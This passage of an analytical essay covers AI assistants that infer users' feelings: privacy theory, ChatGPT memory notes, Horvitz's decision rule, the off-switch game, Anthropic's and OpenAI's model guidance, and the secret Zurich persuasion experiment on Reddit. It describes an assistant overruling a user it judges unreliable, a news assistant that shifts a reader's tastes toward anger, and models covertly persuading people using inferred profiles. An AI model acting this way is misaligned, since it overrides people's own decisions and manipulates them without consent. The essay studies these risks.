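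Others think privacy requires less. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a breach involves getting the information in a wrongful way, and ChatGPT used only what the man typed. Kevin Macnish argues that people lose privacy only when somebody actually gains access to the information, and nobody read this note. But the note leaves the man exposed to whatever OpenAI later decides to do with it. A neighbour who secretly copies a house key takes away the owner's control over who can come in, even if the neighbour never uses the key.

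In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can itself wrong someone. In their example, a man who has been sober for eight months gets through a reception without drinking, but a guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells it, and he sees from her face that she thinks he has started drinking again. Basu and Schroeder argue that her belief wrongs him even before she says or does anything, and that he could reasonably want an apology for it. They conclude that a belief that could wrong someone needs stronger evidence than an ordinary one. On that view, ChatGPT would need stronger evidence to note that a user drinks too much than to note that he likes Nirvana.

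The example depends on a marriage, though. The man is hurt because his wife, of all people, should have trusted him, and it's doubtful that software can let anyone down in this way. Whether ChatGPT has beliefs is also disputed. But OpenAI owes its users some care, and it built a system that records conclusions about them and treats those conclusions as true, so the standard of evidence can apply to the company whether or not the software has beliefs. The standard protects users less against a well-supported conclusion, which on Basu and Schroeder's account would not wrong the man, however private its subject.

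The main reply to both arguments is that people read one another's minds all day. Bumbăcea points out that much of this is automatic, and imagines having to text a friend for permission before wondering how she felt when the boss insulted her. If mind-reading without consent were always wrong, friends would wrong each other all the time. Bumbăcea suggests that we give up some of our claim to mental privacy by taking part in social life. Somebody who says "I like philosophy" invites the listener to work out what kind of liking it is. But Bumbăcea admits that it is hard to say where the invitation stops. If everything a person does in public counts as an invitation, even a colleague who can read every passing thought does nothing wrong.

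The reply works well for inferences that a conversation needs. If a man asks how to word a message to a friend he hasn't seen for a year, ChatGPT can hardly help without some idea of what he feels about the friend. The reply is much weaker as a defence of the note, because he can accept that friends will guess at his feelings without accepting a written record of them. A friend who notices that he is lonely forgets most of the evening by the following week, and he can usually tell something about what the friend is thinking too. ChatGPT keeps the conclusion in writing, and he can't see what OpenAI plans to do with it.

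Bumbăcea also considers whether the motive is what makes intrusive mind-reading wrong. On this view, it is good to imagine a friend's sadness out of concern, but not for entertainment. It isn't clear that a language model has motives of the right kind, but the company has purposes, and keeping a note to give better answers differs from keeping the same note to sell things. Bumbăcea adds that people value being able to tell others how they feel, which they can't do if the others already know. Someone who has decided to say that he is lonely may not want to find that ChatGPT had already recorded it.

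So an inference can wrong someone before anybody uses it, most plausibly when it goes beyond what the conversation called for and the system keeps it. The wrong to the man is small, but it would be larger if the note were careless or about something he had taken care to hide.

### Contextual integrity and one note

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum fully set out her theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. The theory does not require sorting information into public and private. Five things describe a flow: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. For example, patients tell doctors in confidence about their drinking. A doctor who tells a specialist normally respects the norms of medicine,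 but one who tells the patient's employer breaches them, because the recipient and the terms have changed even though the information is the same.

A breach of existing norms counts against a new practice but doesn't rule it out. Nissenbaum then asks whose interests the practice serves, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it helps the setting achieve its purpose. The answers can justify the new practice. For example, when hospitals began sharing records electronically, they changed how medical information moved, often to patients' benefit.

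One note that Dash and colleagues print begins, "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". It also describes the user as looking for more companionship. They don't print the conversation behind the note, so suppose the user had asked how to meet people in a new city.

Within that conversation, the flow of information looks fine. The user shares personal information to get advice, and ChatGPT uses it to give that advice. If ChatGPT inferred the user's loneliness from the question, the kind of information has changed from a request about clubs to a claim about the user's feelings. That is a reason for caution, but advice on meeting people plausibly needs some such guess.

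Three weeks later the user asks for help with a cover letter, and ChatGPT can draw on the note. The person and the recipient are the same, but the terms have changed, because the user disclosed the feeling to get advice about friends. A career adviser who had read a client's diary would be breaking the norms of career advice, even if she never mentioned it. The note might still pass Nissenbaum's second test if it improved the help, as it could if the user asked whether to take a job working alone from home, but it's hard to see how it would help with a cover letter.

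Using the note to select an advertisement is harder to defend. The users in Monteiro and colleagues' study were much less comfortable when the purpose was to sell something. Advertisers never see the note, which makes OpenAI's arrangement milder than handing it over. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive topics such as mental health, but that rule governs where an ad appears and doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from using a memory of a user's loneliness to help choose an ad shown beside a recipe.

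The theory is weak here because it relies on settings with norms, and a general assistant has hardly any of its own yet. The same user may treat ChatGPT as a search engine and, later that day, as a confidant. OpenAI and its users may well disagree about which comparison fits. Norms also follow practice. If people get used to assistants that remember everything, a flow of information that looks like a breach today may look normal in ten years, and only Nissenbaum's second step would still provide grounds for objecting to it.

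### A right to reasonable inferences

Contextual integrity offers little help in judging whether the note is sound. That question is central to *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), in which the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European data-protection law gives people decent control over the data they provide, but much less over what companies infer from it. In 2014, for instance, the EU's highest court held that the legal analysis in a residence-permit file was not the applicant's personal data. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use the right to correct such data to change wrong answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt read these cases as giving people little power to challenge how others assess them.

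Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but used for an important decision. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and show that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable.

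The loneliness note might pass the first of these tests, since the user volunteered the evidence while asking for help with the same problem. The note would be much harder to justify if ChatGPT had inferred the loneliness from the user typing at two in the morning. Its relevance depends on the use, which is easy to justify for advice about meeting people but not for a cover letter. OpenAI would have to produce evidence that such notes are reliable, and the evidence described earlier is not encouraging. Models given teenagers' private messages did about as well as chance at predicting how supported the teenagers felt, which is close to predicting whether someone is lonely.

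The proposal improves on asking for consent because it makes the company justify its methods. OpenAI can test a method that users can't assess because they have never heard of it. But OpenAI would have to justify kinds of note, such as "emotions, inferred from several chats, for use in later advice", because it could not justify millions of notes one at a time. A method that is reliable for a kind of note can still be wrong about a particular person. The right to challenge notes is therefore essential, and people can only challenge notes they know about. The reliability test could also push companies to collect more data about their users to make their inferences more accurate.

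In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, Chesterman (2026) proposes that the law consider whether a company drew sensitive inferences, needed them and used them to shape the user's behaviour. Necessity is a stricter test than relevance. The note about the user's loneliness is relevant to whether they should take a remote job, but ChatGPT doesn't need it because it could ask how they feel about working alone.

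### What the remedies give back to the user

Deletion is the oldest remedy and the one OpenAI offers most fully. Users can switch memory off, correct the summary or delete a saved note. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list further controls added during 2026, including a single command that deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off, and a setting that keeps one project's memory separate from everything else. These give users some control over what happens next, but to remove a conclusion permanently they must still delete both the note and the chat it came from. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces how often ChatGPT raises a subject but does not delete the source.

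To delete a note, the user also has to know it exists. OpenAI says that the summary may leave out details, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Garimella found identifying information about other people, such as partners, children and colleagues, in the notes of 205 of the 766 users. These people have no access to the notes. A man's ex-wife, for example, can't correct what ChatGPT has recorded about her moods, because she doesn't know the record exists.

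Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if it looks sensitive and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general question about strategies for quitting. They tested it on about 36 messages. Depending on the version, GPT-4o judged that 94% or 100% of the rewrites revealed less about the user than the originals, and the researchers found that 87% or 91% kept the usefulness of the answer.

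This gives users a choice before they disclose anything, when it matters most. But the test compared the wording of messages, and ChatGPT may still draw conclusions from less personal wording. Someone who spends every night for a week asking general questions about quitting cannabis has given a fairly clear hint, which ChatGPT can more easily pick up with a memory that spans many chats. A lonely person who rewrites their question as "How do adults make friends?" also gets advice for adults in general and loses the chance to tell somebody, which was part of the point. And the tool leaves users to protect themselves message by message, while the company changes nothing.

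A dashboard shows users what the model has inferred from their disclosures, without changing the disclosures themselves. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first one that users could try, built on an open model from Meta. While a language model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers, and some patterns in them correspond to the kind of person who seems to be typing. The researchers had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise each attribute from the numbers. On invented conversations held back for testing, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The dashboard displayed the results beside the chat, each with a confidence percentage, and updated them as the conversation went on.

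Users could also change the model's picture of them, because the researchers had found how to push the internal numbers towards one attribute or another. In one alarming example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers set its estimate of the user's social class to low. A user who saw only the second answer would not have known that this estimate had changed it. The 19 people who tried the dashboard liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and some used it to spot biased answers. Most of them were students or researchers with a technical background, so other people may find it less useful.

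OpenAI's memory summary is the closest thing ordinary ChatGPT users have to a dashboard. It covers far more of a person's life than the four attributes that Chen and colleagues' probes measure, but the system writes it for the user to read. The probes read the model's internal state directly, which matters because models often describe their own workings incorrectly. Ideally, users would have both and could check one against the other.

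Extending the dashboard from social class to loneliness would be difficult. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations with invented users, and had to drop non-binary people because the conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Probes for loneliness trained in the same way would detect a language model's portrayal of how lonely people type. That would still be worth knowing if the portrayal affects the model's responses. But users could easily mistake a display reading "lonely: 80%" for a finding about themselves, much as participants in the personality study described earlier accepted the model's scores. A dashboard for moods would have to make clear that it shows the model's assumptions.

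ChatGPT could also ask before it saves anything sensitive, which is roughly what OpenAI promised in its older policy. This would not have interrupted the people Dash and colleagues studied very often. They sent 22,971 messages in the conversations where ChatGPT saved something. About 145 of the resulting notes contained specially protected data and about 150 recorded an emotion, so ChatGPT would have asked at most once every 80 messages or so. Asking would be harder under the newer design, because ChatGPT may reach its conclusion overnight, when the user is away. It would have to ask the next time the user came back, when they might want help with something unrelated.

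## Assistants that guess what a user wants: act, ask or do nothing

An assistant that can send email, move meetings and spend money has to decide several times a day whether a guess about its user is good enough to act on. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed a rule for that decision, and researchers who build assistants still cite it.

Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read each email as its user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

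### The rule with numbers

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, found by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a friend emails a woman to suggest dinner on Thursday, and her assistant could accept and book a table. If she wants that, its value to her is 10. If she doesn't, its value is −20, because she has to cancel and explain. Asking her first subtracts 1 either way.

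| Option | She wants the dinner | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and book | 10 | −20 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that she wants it, acting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), asking is worth 10p − 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above 0.1. Acting beats asking only when the expected loss from an unwanted booking, 20(1 − p), is less than the 1 lost by asking, which happens when p is above 0.95. If the assistant couldn't ask, it should act when p is above two-thirds.

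The value of the dinner doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking, because she also gets the dinner if the assistant asks first. How sure the assistant must be to act without asking depends only on how much worse a mistake would be than a question. If a mistake would be 1,000 times as bad, as sending an unwanted resignation letter might be, the assistant needs to be 99.9% sure. If it would be twice as bad, as opening the wrong page of a calendar might be, 50% is enough.

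Even an assistant that knew for certain what the user wanted would do better than one that asked by exactly 1, the amount subtracted for asking. So when people are there to ask, the case for inferring what they want depends on questions being burdensome or on people being unable to answer them well.

Horvitz expected the figures to change with the situation. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and users in a hurry lose more when the assistant fails to act. LookOut also delayed its offers after long messages, because Horvitz had found that people wanted time to read them first.

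### What the rule leaves out

The rule assigns penalties to interruptions and mistakes but gives no weight to the woman's claim to decide for herself. Suppose she is busy, so that a question carries a penalty of 5. The assistant should now ask only when p is between 0.5 and 0.75. Above 0.75 it should book without asking, even though a quarter of the bookings made at that threshold would be unwanted. The rule therefore gives her less say the busier she is. Horvitz's point about concentration is a reason to ask more often, since an unwanted booking might now carry a penalty of 40, but that only raises the threshold to 0.875.

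Defenders of the rule can include their claim in the numbers. If a user dislikes having things done without being asked, a dinner she wanted might be worth only 8 to her when the assistant books it without asking. Asking is still worth 9, so it is better than acting, however sure the assistant is. This works, but it treats her authority over her own evening as a preference, which somebody has to estimate and which a more bothersome question could outweigh. On most accounts of autonomy, whether to leave her job is her decision even if she wouldn't much mind someone else making it.

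LookOut handled this better by letting users set the utilities themselves, or just the two thresholds. If a user sets the threshold for acting at 0.95, the assistant has her permission to act at that level of confidence. But few people could say whether they would prefer 0.95 or 0.9, and a single setting would have to cover both a dinner and a resignation.

The rule also works only if p is accurate. Suppose the assistant is 96% sure in cases where it is right 80% of the time. It will act, which is worth 4 on average, when asking would have been worth 7. Such overconfidence is a danger when the assistant is guessing at feelings, which models often misjudge.

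The rule also treats what the user wants as already formed and fixed, but she may have had no view about Thursday until the assistant asked.

### Machines that are unsure what people value

In LookOut the designer or the user supplied the values, and the program was uncertain only about p. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, introduced assistance games, in which the machine is also uncertain about the values. A person and a machine act in the same setting, and both succeed to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied, but only the person knows them. The machine can therefore do better by learning from what she does, which gives her a reason to make her actions informative, for example by chopping the first onion slowly so that a kitchen robot can see how fine she likes it.

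The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows why such a machine would let people stop it. Suppose an assistant could move a woman's train journey to an earlier departure, and estimates a 60% chance that the change is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Moving the journey is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the change and waiting for her answer is worth 6 on average, because she will approve it if it is good for her and block it if it is bad. In general, if u is the value of an action to her, waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0), which is never less than either the average of u or 0. A machine that shares her goals but is uncertain about them therefore does at least as well by waiting for her answer as by acting or doing nothing, as long as waiting does no harm in itself and she judges correctly.

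People don't always judge correctly, though. Suppose the assistant assigns a 95% probability to the earlier train being better for her, and estimates that she chooses wrongly one time in five. Waiting for her answer is now worth 7.4, and going ahead without her is worth 8.5. The assistant defers only while it is uncertain and rates her judgement as reliable. If it infers that she is distressed or confused, it lowers that rating and so has a reason to overrule her. Assistance games give the machine good reasons to consult people, but only for the information they provide, and a person's claim to decide has no weight of its own.

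### When the assistant changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues, examines the assumption that people's wants are fixed. In its mathematical model, a person's preferences are part of the situation the system acts on, so the system's actions can change them.

In an invented example, a news assistant tries to satisfy its reader as much as possible over a year. She likes careful local reporting, which satisfies her at 6 out of 10 each day, for a total of 2,190 over the year. Stories chosen to make her angry satisfy her at only 3, but after thirty days she would acquire a taste for them and they would satisfy her at 9, bringing the year's total to 3,105. An assistant that plans ahead to satisfy whatever wants she has at the time would do better by that measure if it changed her tastes, and it could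 do so without any wish to harm her or any false belief about what she likes.

Several remedies are possible, but each has a drawback. If the whole year is judged by the tastes she started with, anger scores 3 every day, or 1,095 for the year, and local reporting wins. But the same standard would count against an assistant that helped her learn to enjoy difficult music, if she began the year preferring simple tunes. Judging by the tastes she ends up with is worse, because it rewards the assistant for giving her tastes that are easy to satisfy. The designer could ask what she would have come to want without the assistant's influence, but if she consults it every day, there may be no good way to find out. The assistant could also be limited to changes that she would approve of both before and after, but that would rule out much ordinary education.

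Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that each either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious. They also found that making a system short-sighted helps only partly. A news assistant that counted only today's score would stay with local reporting, which scores 6, over the angry stories, which score 3. But if the angry stories scored 7 with her from the first day, the assistant would show her those, and they would change her even though it hadn't planned that. Training that rewards engagement carries the same risk.

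Most later work proposes that assistants aim at something other than satisfying preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an assistant should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. For a news assistant, these might include an editor's duty not to cultivate anger for its own sake, regardless of satisfaction scores. Like contextual integrity, this approach works best where a role has established norms, and a general assistant has few. Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues propose in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that the relationship between user and assistant be judged as it develops, including whether it supports the user's psychological needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others. These needs probably change more slowly than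 tastes, which makes them a steadier standard, but someone still has to judge whether a given evening with an assistant met them.

This matters when someone consults an assistant daily for years about work, friends and money, because by then the assistant's earlier suggestions will have shaped many of the wants it is trying to infer. It matters little for a single request, such as planning a dinner on Thursday.

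### Whether better guesses help users

Three studies from 2026 bear on whether assistants should try harder to infer what users are thinking. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people who build AI products in the United States how they would design systems to do this. Each of the 13 two-hour sessions paired someone from engineering with someone from design. Each pair chose one of six stories in which an AI system misreads people, and drew a storyboard in which it does better. In one story, three friends are planning a holiday. Two agree to an itinerary while the third, Lily, stays quiet, and the assistant announces that it has booked everything.

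Most of the pairs designed systems that suggested something or asked for confirmation before acting. All three pairs who worked on the holiday had the assistant propose other dates or plans and leave the booking alone. One pair turned a cooking robot that had interrupted a couple's date into a small tablet, and discussed having it chime to offer help. In two storyboards, the system responded best to an exhausted woman coming home by switching itself off. These choices fit Horvitz's rule well, because the practitioners doubted that a system could ever be sure what someone was feeling.

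The designers were much less restrained about collecting evidence. A typical storyboard combined two to five kinds of data, drawn from a list that included facial expressions, heart rate and health records. One pair gave the assistant Lily's medical information so that it could find out why she was quiet. It worked out that she was in pain and suggested gentler plans. The pair then realised that it could not explain the suggestion to her friends without revealing her condition, or hide the reason without misleading them. Another designer pointed out that a friend could just ask Lily why she was quiet.

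That remark points to a gap in Horvitz's rule, which takes the evidence as given and so leaves out the downside of collecting it. If the assistant reads Lily's medical records to raise p from 0.6 to 0.97, the calculation includes the benefit of avoiding a question but not the loss of privacy. A private message asking whether the plan suits her would have taken her a few seconds, and she could have chosen how much to say. However, the study may exaggerate how willing the practitioners were to collect data. Wang and colleagues told them to ignore real-world constraints, and the storyboard had one frame for collecting information and another for inferring the right state of mind, so a design in which the assistant simply asked would have fitted it badly. In the discussions afterwards, several practitioners worried that users would have no way to stop the monitoring.

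The best argument for inferring anyway is that people often can't say what they need. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes that argument and describes a system built on it. The system takes screenshots of a person's computer for several days, and language models turn these into plain observations, such as that the person opened a timer app. A model then groups observations from each day that seem to share a motive or to conflict, and suggests explanations for them. It repeats the process on those explanations to find motives that recur across days. One observation can support several explanations, so volunteering for extra work might point to overcommitment or to putting off something harder.

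Nine people gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to +3, to statements about themselves from this system and from an earlier one that sticks closer to the facts. On average, they rated the new system's statements much higher for depth (1.17 against −0.37) and lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). Zhao and colleagues say that the depth came without a loss of accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but a result from nine people is weak evidence of no loss. The ratings also measure whether people agreed with the statements, which is weak evidence that the statements were accurate, as the personality study suggested. One participant said that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the conclusions. That may be so, but the study had no way to distinguish such an insight from a statement vague enough to fit most people.

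The system mistakenly treated one man's cooking with friends as a problem because it took time from his research, which left him wondering whether he did cook too much. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was bad. That was a value judgement for him to make, and no number of screenshots could have settled it. The system had observed another participant only during her spring break, and she didn't recognise its description as her usual self.

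Zhao and colleagues also built an assistant, Dawn, that uses these conclusions to decide what to offer. Twelve people rated 140 proposed actions, half from Dawn and half from a version that had information only about the task. They rated Dawn's proposals higher for meeting their underlying needs (4.60 out of 7 against 3.84) and rated the two versions equally useful in the moment (4.87 each). For a woman writing a report on AI and social media, the task-only version offered an outline. Dawn had inferred that she browsed social media to cope with difficult work, and offered to split the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. Participants mostly judged the proposals rather than their results, so the study shows that people liked the idea of such help but is weaker evidence that it helped them.

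Dawn considers a task only if a language model scores it above 0.75 for how much personal assistance would add, and the paper cites Horvitz for this step. But the score isn't the probability that the user wants help, and the researchers chose 0.75 from pilot tests, without estimating how much harm a mistake would do or how much a question would bother the user. On the figures used for the dinner, an assistant that was 75% sure should ask. Dawn in effect asks, because it proposes actions and lets the user add information before it starts. Zhao and colleagues suggest also having users edit the proposals, to keep the system from becoming paternalistic.

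Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested the assumption behind all this work, that a model with better theory of mind will be more helpful. They took GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B and applied techniques that raise scores on story-based tests like the one about Sally's marble. Two techniques were prompts, such as one telling the model to take the other person's perspective, and the other two were further training. The researchers then tried the models in simulated conversations.

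On tasks with a definite goal, such as mathematics, coding and editing a document, none of the techniques improved results by a statistically significant amount, and one made the small model significantly worse at physics. Results were better in emotional support, where the best versions of GPT-4o raised its average score on one set of counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58, with larger gains for listening and empathy. Further training made the small model worse on ethics, by up to 0.40 points. Finally, 100 people each held a three-round conversation about a problem such as a job crisis and ranked the competing replies. They showed no significant preference for the improved models over the originals, and hardly agreed on the rankings.

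Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may make better use of these techniques. But Horvitz's rule suggests the gains could still be small, because a better guess helps only if it changes what the assistant does. If the evidence about the dinner moves p from 0.3 to 0.6, the assistant should ask in both cases, and the woman gains nothing. In a conversation, asking the next question also usually takes little effort. When a user mentioned having taken photos at an art gallery, the original model invited questions, while the improved ones speculated about what the user might want to know. Some people will find that attentive, but others would rather finish the thought themselves.

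### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

The companies that make assistants have also written down how their models should guess what users want. Anthropic's rules for its model Claude are in a document it calls a constitution and uses in training. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of the current version, *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The current version, which OpenAI introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

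Askell and Carlsmith distinguish what someone asks for from the goal behind it and from standards the person would never think to mention. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Pointing out a problem is a useful addition to Horvitz's three options because it takes little effort and leaves the decision with the user. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But the constitution also counts asking more questions than a simple task needs as a failing, so it describes the same trade-off as Horvitz but does not quantify it.

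OpenAI bases its whole approach on faithfulness to intent, which it describes as helping people pursue what matters to them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. That makes sense for a product with a long memory, but it makes unsupported notes more dangerous, because the model can faithfully follow an intention that it recorded wrongly.

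The documents differ more in how they treat choices. Under the constitution, users have the right to make decisions about matters within their own lives. If Claude disagrees with the way someone wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concern but should then try to fix it their way. OpenAI's value of human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These aims usually go together, but they can conflict. A model trying to strengthen people's abilities might explain a method to someone who only wanted the answer. Askell and Carlsmith accept any reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, so someone who asks for code doesn't have to be taught how to write it. This test is close to Frankfurt's account of autonomy and has the same practical difficulty, because Claude has to infer what the person would endorse.

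Anthropic's document gives wellbeing a larger place than OpenAI's does. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. OpenAI's nearest value is care, which Newsroom America describes as attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This plainly covers people other than the user but is less explicit about the user's own long-term good, which may make a model less likely to pry, but also less likely to mention something a friend would.

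Anthropic concedes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs may fall short of these rules. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the old one line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also complained that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases.

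### A risky but legal plan

Suppose a woman of forty asks her assistant for a budget and a resignation letter so that she can leave a secure job and put her £30,000 savings into opening a café. The assistant can send email from her account, and it has a note in memory from March that she was miserable at work.

Under the constitution, Claude should write both documents properly. The plan concerns her own life, so Claude may say that it thinks the risk is high, but it shouldn't lecture her or quietly write a weak letter to make her give up. Her final goal is presumably a café that survives, so Claude should tell her if the budget leaves out business rates or if the money would run out in seven months. Judging by the note from March, she may mainly want to get away from her manager, and Claude could mention this if she seemed unsure. But rewriting her plan as a job search would assume too much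 about what she really wants.

A model that followed OpenAI's Spec would probably do much the same for slightly different reasons. It would write what she asked for to be faithful to her intent, and show her the seven-month figure to support human agency, since the figure helps her choose. Care might also lead it to ask whether anyone else depends on her salary, a reasonable question that Claude might not think of as quickly.

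If she says "sort out my resignation", she may want the letter drafted or sent. An unwanted draft does her almost no harm, so the assistant should just write it. But it should ask before sending the letter, even if it is 99% sure, because an unwanted resignation could lose her the job. Horvitz's rule and the constitution's advice on ambiguity again both support this approach.

Suppose instead the assistant remembers that for the past week she has been writing to it at four in the morning, with a new business idea each night, and has mentioned spending a lot of money. She tells it to send the letter now. Her instruction is clear, so p, the probability that she wants the letter sent, is close to 1, and under Horvitz's rule the assistant should send it. Concern about her health could lower p only if the assistant redefined it as the probability that she would want the letter sent if she were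 well. Nothing she typed could then raise p very far, because the assistant could interpret each new instruction as another symptom.

Both documents leave this to the model's judgement. They list considerations that can conflict, much as Ross's prima facie duties do, and set no level of suspicion at which concern for her wellbeing should outweigh her instruction. The assistant can at least be open about its guess. It can tell her that she has been awake most of the week, that a resignation is hard to take back, and that it could hold the letter until the afternoon if she likes. The message is only an irritation if she is simply excited and has had the plan for years, but it gives her a chance to stop if she is ill.

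If she refuses the delay, the case for sending the letter is stronger than it may look. The assistant's only evidence is a few late nights and some spending. If it is wrong about her and holds the letter, that is hard paternalism. A friend who knew her well might be right to hide her phone until she had slept, but the friend could also visit her to see how she was, which the assistant cannot do.

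## The Reddit experiment in personalised persuasion

The assistant with the resignation letter used its guesses about a woman to do what she asked, but such guesses can also be used to change someone's mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly had language models argue with people on the discussion site Reddit. For some of these people, another model first read what they had written elsewhere on the site and guessed personal details about them.

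The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit with almost four million members. Users post opinions there for others to argue against. If a reply changes the poster's view, even in part, the poster awards it a delta (∆). The researchers could therefore use deltas to measure persuasion, and the posters had already asked to hear opposing views.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View*. A model first discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, which some of the models lacked. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balanced by topic and reading difficulty. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation,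 which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the third condition, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on replies that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a successful member of the community.

In every condition, the software produced 16 draft replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

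The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped the posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-styled | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

All three conditions did far better than the human baseline, but the comparison favours the models because the baseline includes every hasty human reply, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16. More than half the posts also dropped out of the sample, and if people were more likely to delete a post when the replies annoyed them, the results from the remaining posts overstate the models' success. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about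 8%, a count that seems to include deleted posts and follow-up replies. A delta shows only what someone was willing to say in public that day, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted a week.

### What the profiles added

The unrounded rates were 18.0% for personalised replies and 16.8% for generic ones, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from personalised replies doing about 7 points worse to about 10 points better. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the profiles, but there is no sign of a large one in these results.

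One likely reason is that the profiles contained very little about anyone's mind. Four of the five attributes were demographic, and only political orientation was a state of mind. For that, the model had to choose between progressive, conservative, centrist and unknown, according to the prompt printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

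The generic models also had better evidence about the poster's beliefs than any profile could give them, because people on r/ChangeMyView explain what they think and why. The abstract's example is a post arguing that schools should pay more to teachers of hard-to-staff subjects, because degrees in those subjects are harder to get and voters would approve a targeted raise more readily. A model can use that reasoning to choose which beliefs to attack, and it gains little from being told that the poster is probably a man in his forties. The abstract also doesn't report any check of whether the profiles were correct, and wrong profiles may have offset some of the benefit of right ones.

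There is some evidence that using a wrong profile makes a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals in both studies. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study.

Other controlled studies disagree about how much tailoring helps. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), giving a model information about the user never added more than one percentage point to its persuasive effect, whichever method the researchers used. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, who found only modest gains over a well-written generic message. The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, cited in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026). GPT-4 out-argued human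 debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but had no statistically significant advantage over them without it.

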